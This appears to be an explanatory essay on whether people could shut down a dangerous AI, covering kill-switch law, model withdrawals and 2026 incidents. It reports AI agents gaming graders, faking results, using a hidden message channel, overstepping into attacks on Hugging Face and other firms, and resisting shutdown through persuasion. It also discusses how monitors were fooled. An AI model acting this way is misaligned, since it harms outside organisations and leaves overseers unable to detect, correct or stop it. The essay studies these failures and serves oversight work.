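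These standards could indirectly help with a shutdown by giving officials a list of whom to call about the largest sites. At the time of the July event, data centres' owners did not have to register with NERC. Wharton describes draft rules that would require owners and operators to register sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. But the 13 accelerators that can hold a trillion-parameter model draw only several kilowatts, thousands of times less than the 50 MW threshold. Colgan and colleagues also point out that the places that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

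### What American officials can order now

If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with the grid "at best a weak backstop". Part of the problem, according to the summary of their findings in Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), is that electricity law makes no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency. It also doesn't anticipate a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away without anyone directing it. Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

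The federal government has emergency powers over electricity. The best known is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department issue temporary orders about connecting, generating and delivering power. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that officials have generally used these orders to let generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, opens with a May 2025 order that told a Michigan utility to halt the planned retirement of a power plant. Government lawyers might try to stretch the same section to cut off a single customer, but these precedents are about keeping power stations on.

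If officials do go to court, they would be wise to seek an order against the data centre's operator before one against the utility. The operator can stop the generators, disconnect the batteries and spare the other tenants. The utility can only cut the grid supply, which leaves the batteries and generators running.

Colgan and colleagues say that officials could not force a shutdown both swiftly and lawfully, but they don't rule out voluntary help. An operator who gets a call from the FBI about a tenant attacking hospitals may well pull the cables within the hour and leave the legal questions for later. In a severe enough emergency, officials might also act first and defend themselves in court afterwards. Both are plausible, but the hardware argument then depends on someone's willingness to take a legal risk on incomplete evidence, which is much less reassuring than having a reliable way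 to switch the system off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give one official clear authority to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives). Two weeks later, Lieu said in a television interview that Congress needed to pass it that year because AI models were already hacking companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In mid-September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. Hall reported at the time that the bill was still in committee.

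The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies with the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut a system down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do any of these after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

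A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and the bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

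A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order. If the company disobeyed, the secretary could give it notice and the opportunity for a hearing, then fine it up to $20 million a day.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This bill is fairly clear about who can give the order, but weak on when. Current models often pursue goals that nobody intended, usually in trivial ways, such as making a failing test pass by editing the test. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, read literally, could include that. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which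 limits the damage from a loose definition but leaves a lot to one official's judgement.

The bill partly covers how a shutdown would be carried out, by requiring companies to build, before an emergency, the means of stopping their models. The secretary would order the company to disable or throttle its own system. There would be no physical switch, as the German broadcaster DW explains. The secretary would later check that the company had obeyed, through an audit or an on-site inspection. The bill does not authorise the secretary to send anyone to turn off the machines, or to give orders to a landlord, an internet carrier or a utility.

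This makes the bill a poor fit for the Brown example. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from the AI technology in question, and a mid-sized firm with one agent probably didn't earn that much. The developer of the original model may well be large enough, but it can't stop the firm's copy. The colocation operator doesn't operate the AI, so the secretary would have no power to order it to do anything. The secretary could widen the definition of a covered company by rule, and would have to review the definition every year, but writing a rule takes time.

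The bill may not cover the incident that helped inspire it. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it is aimed at systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and the sponsors introduced it just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill only covers companies that make the technology available to others and earn money from it. OpenAI says the model behind the break-in was internal and never put on the market, as The Next Web reports. OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the break-in started during testing. Lieu and Moran would have a decent reply, since the bill's definition of red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, requires a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs, but it would be better to settle that question before an agent gets loose.

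Reporting would be slow too. A company would have 15 days from becoming aware of a covered incident to tell the secretary about it. In the Brown example, the agent does most of its damage in a few weeks.

The fines would hurt smaller companies more. A company that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so fines of $20 million a day would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might decide that a week of fines would cost less than a week without its main product. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, which would put the matter back before the courts.

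### Europe, Britain and Texas

The European Union already has a power that the American bill would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market. The Next Web notes that the Commission's AI Office publishes nothing about its use of this power, so outsiders can't tell whether the power has ever been used. It works through the provider, as the American bill would, and mainly covers products on sale. Withdrawing a closed model from the market may lead the provider to turn off the servers behind it, but a firm that already has its own copy of the weights could keep running the model, and stopping that firm would take separate action.

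The British government has declined to create a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full headline places those super intelligences in the US, so the objection seems to be that a British switch wouldn't stop an American system. That is true, and every national law on the subject has the same problem, but it is a weak reason for not preparing to stop a system in Slough, west of London, where there are plenty of data centres. The Brown example, with one agent in one building, could happen there as easily as in Virginia.

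Texas has gone furthest towards a physical switch, to protect its power supply rather than to guard against rogue AI. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power while industrial sites stayed online, and more than 200 people died. In 2024 the head of the state's grid operator warned that demand would nearly double by 2030, largely because of data centres. The legislature responded with Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. According to O'Donovan, the law requires any data centre seeking a grid connection after 2025 to install a switch that can cut its supply in an emergency.

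The law requires the equipment to be in place before an emergency, so that a site can be disconnected quickly without a dispute over whether it is possible. In August 2025, regulators were still working out when and how to use the switches. An industry group had warned legislators that even a momentary interruption could have significant consequences for the governments, police forces, hospitals and banks that rely on data centres.

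A state that wanted to stop an AI could learn a lot from Texas about installing switches and deciding in advance who operates them. But the Texas law was written for electricity shortages, and it requires the switches only at new connections. When a data centre moves to its own generators during a winter storm, it frees up electricity for homes, as the legislators intended, while its computers and any AI on them can keep running.

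## Would people switch off an AI they depend on?

An off switch only helps if someone is willing to use it. Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks the incentives work against using even a switch that is easy to use. He told Hall that a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. The company running the AI loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, and its customers lose services they rely on. People may also disagree about whether the danger is real, and the AI may persuade them to leave it on.

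### What a stop would cost

A company that shuts down its best model loses sales immediately. If its rivals keep theirs running, some customers may never come back. The same pressure discourages companies from slowing development. In an economic model described by the University of Chicago, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety as more firms enter the race. Every firm might prefer a slower race, but none can easily slow down alone. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 report, quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It said a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped, because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

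Customers would suffer much of the harm from a shutdown, and cloud outages give some idea of how much. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted online services for about 15 hours. It began with an error in the automated system that manages one database service's network addresses. The outage affected Snapchat, Roblox, the messaging app Signal, the payment app Venmo and some British banks, although many services recovered within a few hours.

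Estimates of what that outage cost vary widely, and nobody has a good figure for an AI shutdown of the same length, but we can make a rough estimate. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. If a tenth of them each lost half an hour of work during a 15-hour shutdown, at $20 an hour, the loss would be 70 million × $10 = $700 million. This could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and it leaves out the damage when something like a hospital booking system fails without a backup. A safety shutdown could also last much longer than an outage. Engineers can end an outage as soon as they fix the fault, but a dangerous AI should stay off until someone has good evidence that it is safe to restart.

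Stopping the AI may be worth it even at a cost of $700 million. Suppose stopping also costs the developer $100 million in lost sales, and leaving the AI on might cause a $20 billion disaster. For society as a whole, stopping is worth it if the chance of disaster is above 4% ($800 million ÷ $20 billion). But if the developer expects to pay only $1 billion of the damage, stopping is worth it for the developer only if the chance is above 10% ($100 million ÷ $1 billion). At 7%, a developer that considers only its own finances would leave the AI on, even though society would be better off with it off. With other numbers, a developer that doesn't compensate its customers for outages might stop too readily.

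### Fable and Mythos, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access for everyone.

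Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, so Anthropic took at most about seven hours to withdraw a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government also acted much faster than the Brown University researchers thought it could lawfully cut an AI's power. But this order only restricted who could use the models. Anthropic kept the weights and could have kept running them for its American staff.

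The case is less encouraging about whether people would be willing to switch off an AI. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had a lot to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost them almost $10 billion, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

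Anthropic also thought the government was wrong about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases of leading models.

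Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its comparison with other models is a serious argument. Outsiders could repeat the test on the models that were still available. Some observers distrusted the government's motives, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" a few months earlier in a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a munition "in every press release".

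The company and the government disagreed about a danger that engineers could test directly. They would probably find it harder to agree about an AI suspected of hiding its intentions, because engineers might have no demonstration of the danger that they could repeat.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found. The interruption was fairly easy to bear because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Fable had also been out for only three days, so hardly anyone had had time to build a business around it.

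### GPT-4o, which users got back

OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o, which people had been using for more than a year. It released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported on Monday that paying users were getting it back. Altman said that suddenly removing models people depended on for work had been "a mistake".

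In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used a GPT-4o protest hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o in practical ways, such as for work. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, for example by treating it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are not typical users, so the percentages can't show how common such feelings were among users generally. They suggest that attachment can matter at least as much as usefulness to the people who protest.

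Some users also questioned whether OpenAI should be free to remove a model at all. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts from the movement by theme. Almost 10% of them (5,566) fell under user rights and AI governance, which included the limits of a provider's power to change its models.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. The extra six months had given most people time to move to something else, but they would not have that time in an emergency.

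The reversal is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous. The company had removed GPT-4o as part of a product update, and bringing it back was an easy way to keep subscribers. Platformer argued that AI companies should give users several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Many protesters would presumably accept that exception, but they might not believe a company that invoked it, especially if the company had just released a replacement it wanted them to use.

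### Delaying a model that nobody uses yet

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

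*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This seems right, since a company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Anthropic also announced the delay only 11 days after its stock market debut, when it had new shareholders to please. OpenAI has made similar decisions. In August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold, according to *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026). OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

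These decisions are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up part of a lead for safety. They are weaker evidence that a company would switch off a model it is selling, because delaying the next model doesn't break anyone's software or take away anyone's chatbot. Anthropic's current models stayed on sale. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't easily check what evidence would change the company's mind.

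### Persuading the person who holds the switch

An AI that can't reach its off switch may still be able to talk to the people who can. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to keep getting better at persuasion and worries that people are unprepared. *If AI attempts to take over world* (Williams, 2025) quotes him telling CNBC that humans are "used to being the most intelligent things around". If an AI were much better at arguing than its operators, controlling the hardware would help only if they could resist its arguments.

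An AI could discourage people from switching it off without lying. Suppose an operator has ten minutes to decide whether to shut down an AI, and it warns that 40 hospitals are using it to check prescriptions. The warning may be true and important, a way to stay on, or both. The operator might not have time to check with the hospitals.

One defence is to give the switch to someone who never talks to the AI. Another is to decide the rules in advance, as OpenAI has done by expecting staff to pause a model unless they can prove within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. It also matters how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of talking any one manager out of a shutdown, independently of the others:

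- If any one of three managers can order the shutdown, the AI has to persuade all three, and it stays on 12.5% of the time (0.5³).
- If all three managers have to approve the shutdown, the AI only has to persuade one, and it stays on 87.5% of the time.

Companies often require several managers to sign off on an expensive decision, which makes it easier for an AI to persuade them not to shut it down. Letting one person order a shutdown would lead to more false alarms, but that may be acceptable where outages cost little. The managers' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. If they all read the same misleading report written by an AI, having several of them may not help much.

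People can also come to oppose shutting down a model even if it never tries to persuade them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Some GPT-4o users, for example, campaigned to keep it because they liked talking to it.

Those users couldn't switch anything off, but some employees of AI companies can. Lotz describes earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The leaders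 of both companies are publicly committed to human control, but if the engineers on duty believed that the AI ought to be in charge, they would need little persuasion to leave it running.

### Losing control while owning every machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any emergency in which someone ought to shut down an AI and doesn't. In this account, that could happen even if no AI escapes or seizes power and each one does what its users ask.

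Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks can't neglect them completely. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

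AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work that people do now. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to faster, cheaper competitors that don't. Workers would lose wages and much of their power as consumers and strikers. Governments could collect taxes from AI companies and use automated police that always carry out orders. AI systems could also produce most news and entertainment and act as friends and advisers, which would affect what people want.

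Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from automation could lobby for laws that allow more of it. A government could tax AI profits and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, but this would make people more dependent on the government without making the government more dependent on them. The milder outcome is that people live comfortably but have little influence over what happens, and the worse one is that AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

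Suppose a ministry has used AI for ten years to assess pension claims and make payments. It owns the servers, and the minister could have them switched off tonight. But the clerks who used to do the work have retired, and nobody else knows how to do it, so millions of pensioners would not be paid. The minister would therefore be very reluctant to switch the AI off. If banks, hospitals and armies depended on AI in the same way, people could own every machine and still find it very hard to switch the AI off.

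An obvious objection is that people already depend on things they can't safely switch off. A city would be in serious trouble after a few days without electricity, but nobody thinks the power grid rules the city. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the grid doesn't decide who gets a pension or advise the minister on pension policy, and that it needs human workers, who can go on strike. (How long AI could manage without human workers is a separate question.) This answer is good if people hand such decisions over to AI, but much less convincing if AI drafts the letters and experienced officials still make the decisions.

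*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The assumption matters because employers and governments would still need people if AI stayed worse than them at a large share of important jobs. AI progress since early 2025 has been fast enough to make the assumption reasonable, but it doesn't show that institutions will hand over authority as quickly as AI learns to do the work.

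People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to resist would be under the same pressures. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, even though it was profitable and many of their citizens were addicted to it. AI might be harder to resist, though, because tobacco companies couldn't offer governments a replacement for their workforce.

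The weakest step in the argument may be the one from losing economic usefulness to losing political power. People can keep political influence after they stop working. In many democracies, retired people vote in large numbers and politicians are careful not to upset them. But other people in those societies still do most of the work, collect the taxes and enforce the law. Nobody has seen whether elections would protect people in a society where people did almost none of this work.

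Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. The pensions ministry could run a simpler test by switching its AI off for a day each year and having staff make the payments. This would cost money and cause some delays, but it would keep staff in practice and show the minister what a real shutdown would involve.

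## Can an AI act against its owners while running on their machines?

Someone willing to switch off an AI also has to know there is a reason to. The fourth premise of the hardware argument assumes they will. In 2026, several AI companies discovered, sometimes months afterward, that their models had attacked outsiders during tests the companies could have stopped at any time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

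On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of hacking tests called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

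OpenAI later let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises investigating what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the trouble usually started with agents given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that there are 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved.

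Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

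Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a second check that would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the check worked.

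By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one of those processes to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Many recognised that this was out of bounds. In reasoning quoted by Wijk and colleagues, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

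The models were running for OpenAI throughout the attack, and its staff could have stopped them but didn't know about the attack until it was over.

### Ten weeks of signs

The agents had been misusing the package store for months. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one of them was looking for a missing file during a training run. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

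On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This is a problem for the hardware argument, because nearly all the safeguards it relies on were in place. The detector worked, people investigated the alert and found the right cause, and they had an off switch. With hindsight they made the wrong decision, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the activity might understandably have looked harmless, because agents in a hacking test were acting like hackers on an internal network, and nobody outside the company had complained.

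A week later the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Some of the leaders' colleagues had known about the board since June at the latest. The people who decide on a shutdown may therefore lack information that others in the company have.

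Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

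By then OpenAI was responding to another alert, which had arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned its own systems. The alert was correct and led staff to shut down the ExploitGym runs, but they only began stopping them at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own stores and took full control of one of its machines.

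The decision to stop the tests came 68 days after the first message on the board and 22 days after the June alert. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since the agents hadn't expected to run out of budget together. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

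Hugging Face dealt with the rest on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion, which unfolded over a weekend, by using language models to pick out real threats from its security alerts. It closed the flaw, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents had broken in or which model they ran on. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

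Control of hardware helped here because the victim, Hugging Face, could keep the agents out of its own machines. But it couldn't switch any of them off, so its control would not have protected their next target.

The agents that Hugging Face locked out don't seem to have resisted much. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

Stopping most of the agents also didn't undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI hadn't revoked the keys because it didn't know it needed to.

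Once OpenAI understood the situation, it blocked ExploitGym, completely so by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. They then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdowns worked as soon as staff carried them out, and no agent prevented them, which supports the hardware argument. But OpenAI's first count missed a version even though the company was looking for its own models on its own systems, which should be the easiest search of this kind.

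### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet.

The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so about seven months had passed before the company knew that its model had attacked anyone. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

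All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The test environment was set up incorrectly and had an open internet connection, although Claude, according to its instructions, was in a simulation with no internet access. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
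| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't |
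| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Control of the hardware did not end any of these incidents. Anthropic had at least ten hours to cut off each run, but nobody was watching for the problem. The internal research model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic's researchers restarted it from various points in the same transcript.

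These cases also weaken the seemingly safe assumption that an owner can cut the network connection, because the people running the tests thought they had already done so. Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But an owner who wrongly believes a system is disconnected has no reason to check, and may take risks that would be foolish with a connected system.

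CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The models were being tested at the time, so somebody could presumably have stopped them, but that didn't prevent the break-ins.

The testers had deliberately removed safeguards that customers' versions of the models have. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. These are good reasons to expect fewer attacks from chatbots that the public uses, but they are less reassuring about the developers'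 own laboratories, where the newest models run with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI admits that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and not on research of this kind.

### Too much to read

The agents left extensive evidence. Most of them described what they were doing in plain words, so anyone who had read their reasoning would have understood it quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely considered hiding anything from people. The agents did look for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain some faked results, but the investigators found only small experiments meant to help deceive the automatic grader.

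So OpenAI missed an attack by agents that barely tried to hide it from OpenAI's staff. A more secretive AI would presumably be harder to catch.

Part of the problem is that the investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of word fragments long. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices. The copies made errors that took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but said they couldn't rule this out.

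Anthropic's search was far larger. An automatic filter cut the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending only one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Owners increasingly have to use AI to find out what their AI has been doing.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the first monitors. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude seemed to believe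 that its targets were simulated. The company later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that its own staff had relied too heavily on what the model said about itself.

An owner could also learn of trouble from the agents, but this didn't happen in July. In all their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none in which one tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. A simple improvement for the second problem would be to give every agent a way to contact a person and tell it when to do so. It is uncertain whether agents would use it, since most of them joined in so readily.

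### Hidden operations inside AI companies

Two months before the attack, METR published a study of whether AI agents could set up a rogue deployment inside the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its researchers test their most capable internal models and told them how staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

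Wiblin (2026), who discussed the study on a podcast, says "small" here means something like one extra copy of a leading model. A model running short of compute would have an ordinary reason to take more, because developers train models to finish difficult tasks but also limit the compute they can use. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

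The second conclusion rests partly on the models' lack of skill. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring wrote 16 strategies that would defeat it and 16 that wouldn't. Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. The researcher thought that the monitoring might well miss any particular bad action, but that a rogue model would need to take many such actions and would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

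Some invented numbers show why this is plausible. If each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that leads to a shutdown, the chance of at least one such alarm over 300 actions is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But this depends on people acting on the alarms. If staff dismiss nine out of ten as harmless, the chance per action drops to 0.1% and the total to about 26%. (Real alarms aren't independent, and staff who have dismissed one may be quicker to dismiss the next one like it.)

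The events of July fit both of METR's conclusions fairly well. The agents ran a large unauthorised operation, though they weren't a rogue deployment in the strict sense because OpenAI had started them itself. Most of the agents had stopped before OpenAI knew of the attack, and the rest of the operation ended once Hugging Face, and then OpenAI, investigated and made ending it a priority. METR's reassurance applies only to a company that is investigating and prioritising in this way, which OpenAI wasn't doing for most of the time between May and 19 July. The study is more informative about whether owners can win once they start looking than about whether they will start.

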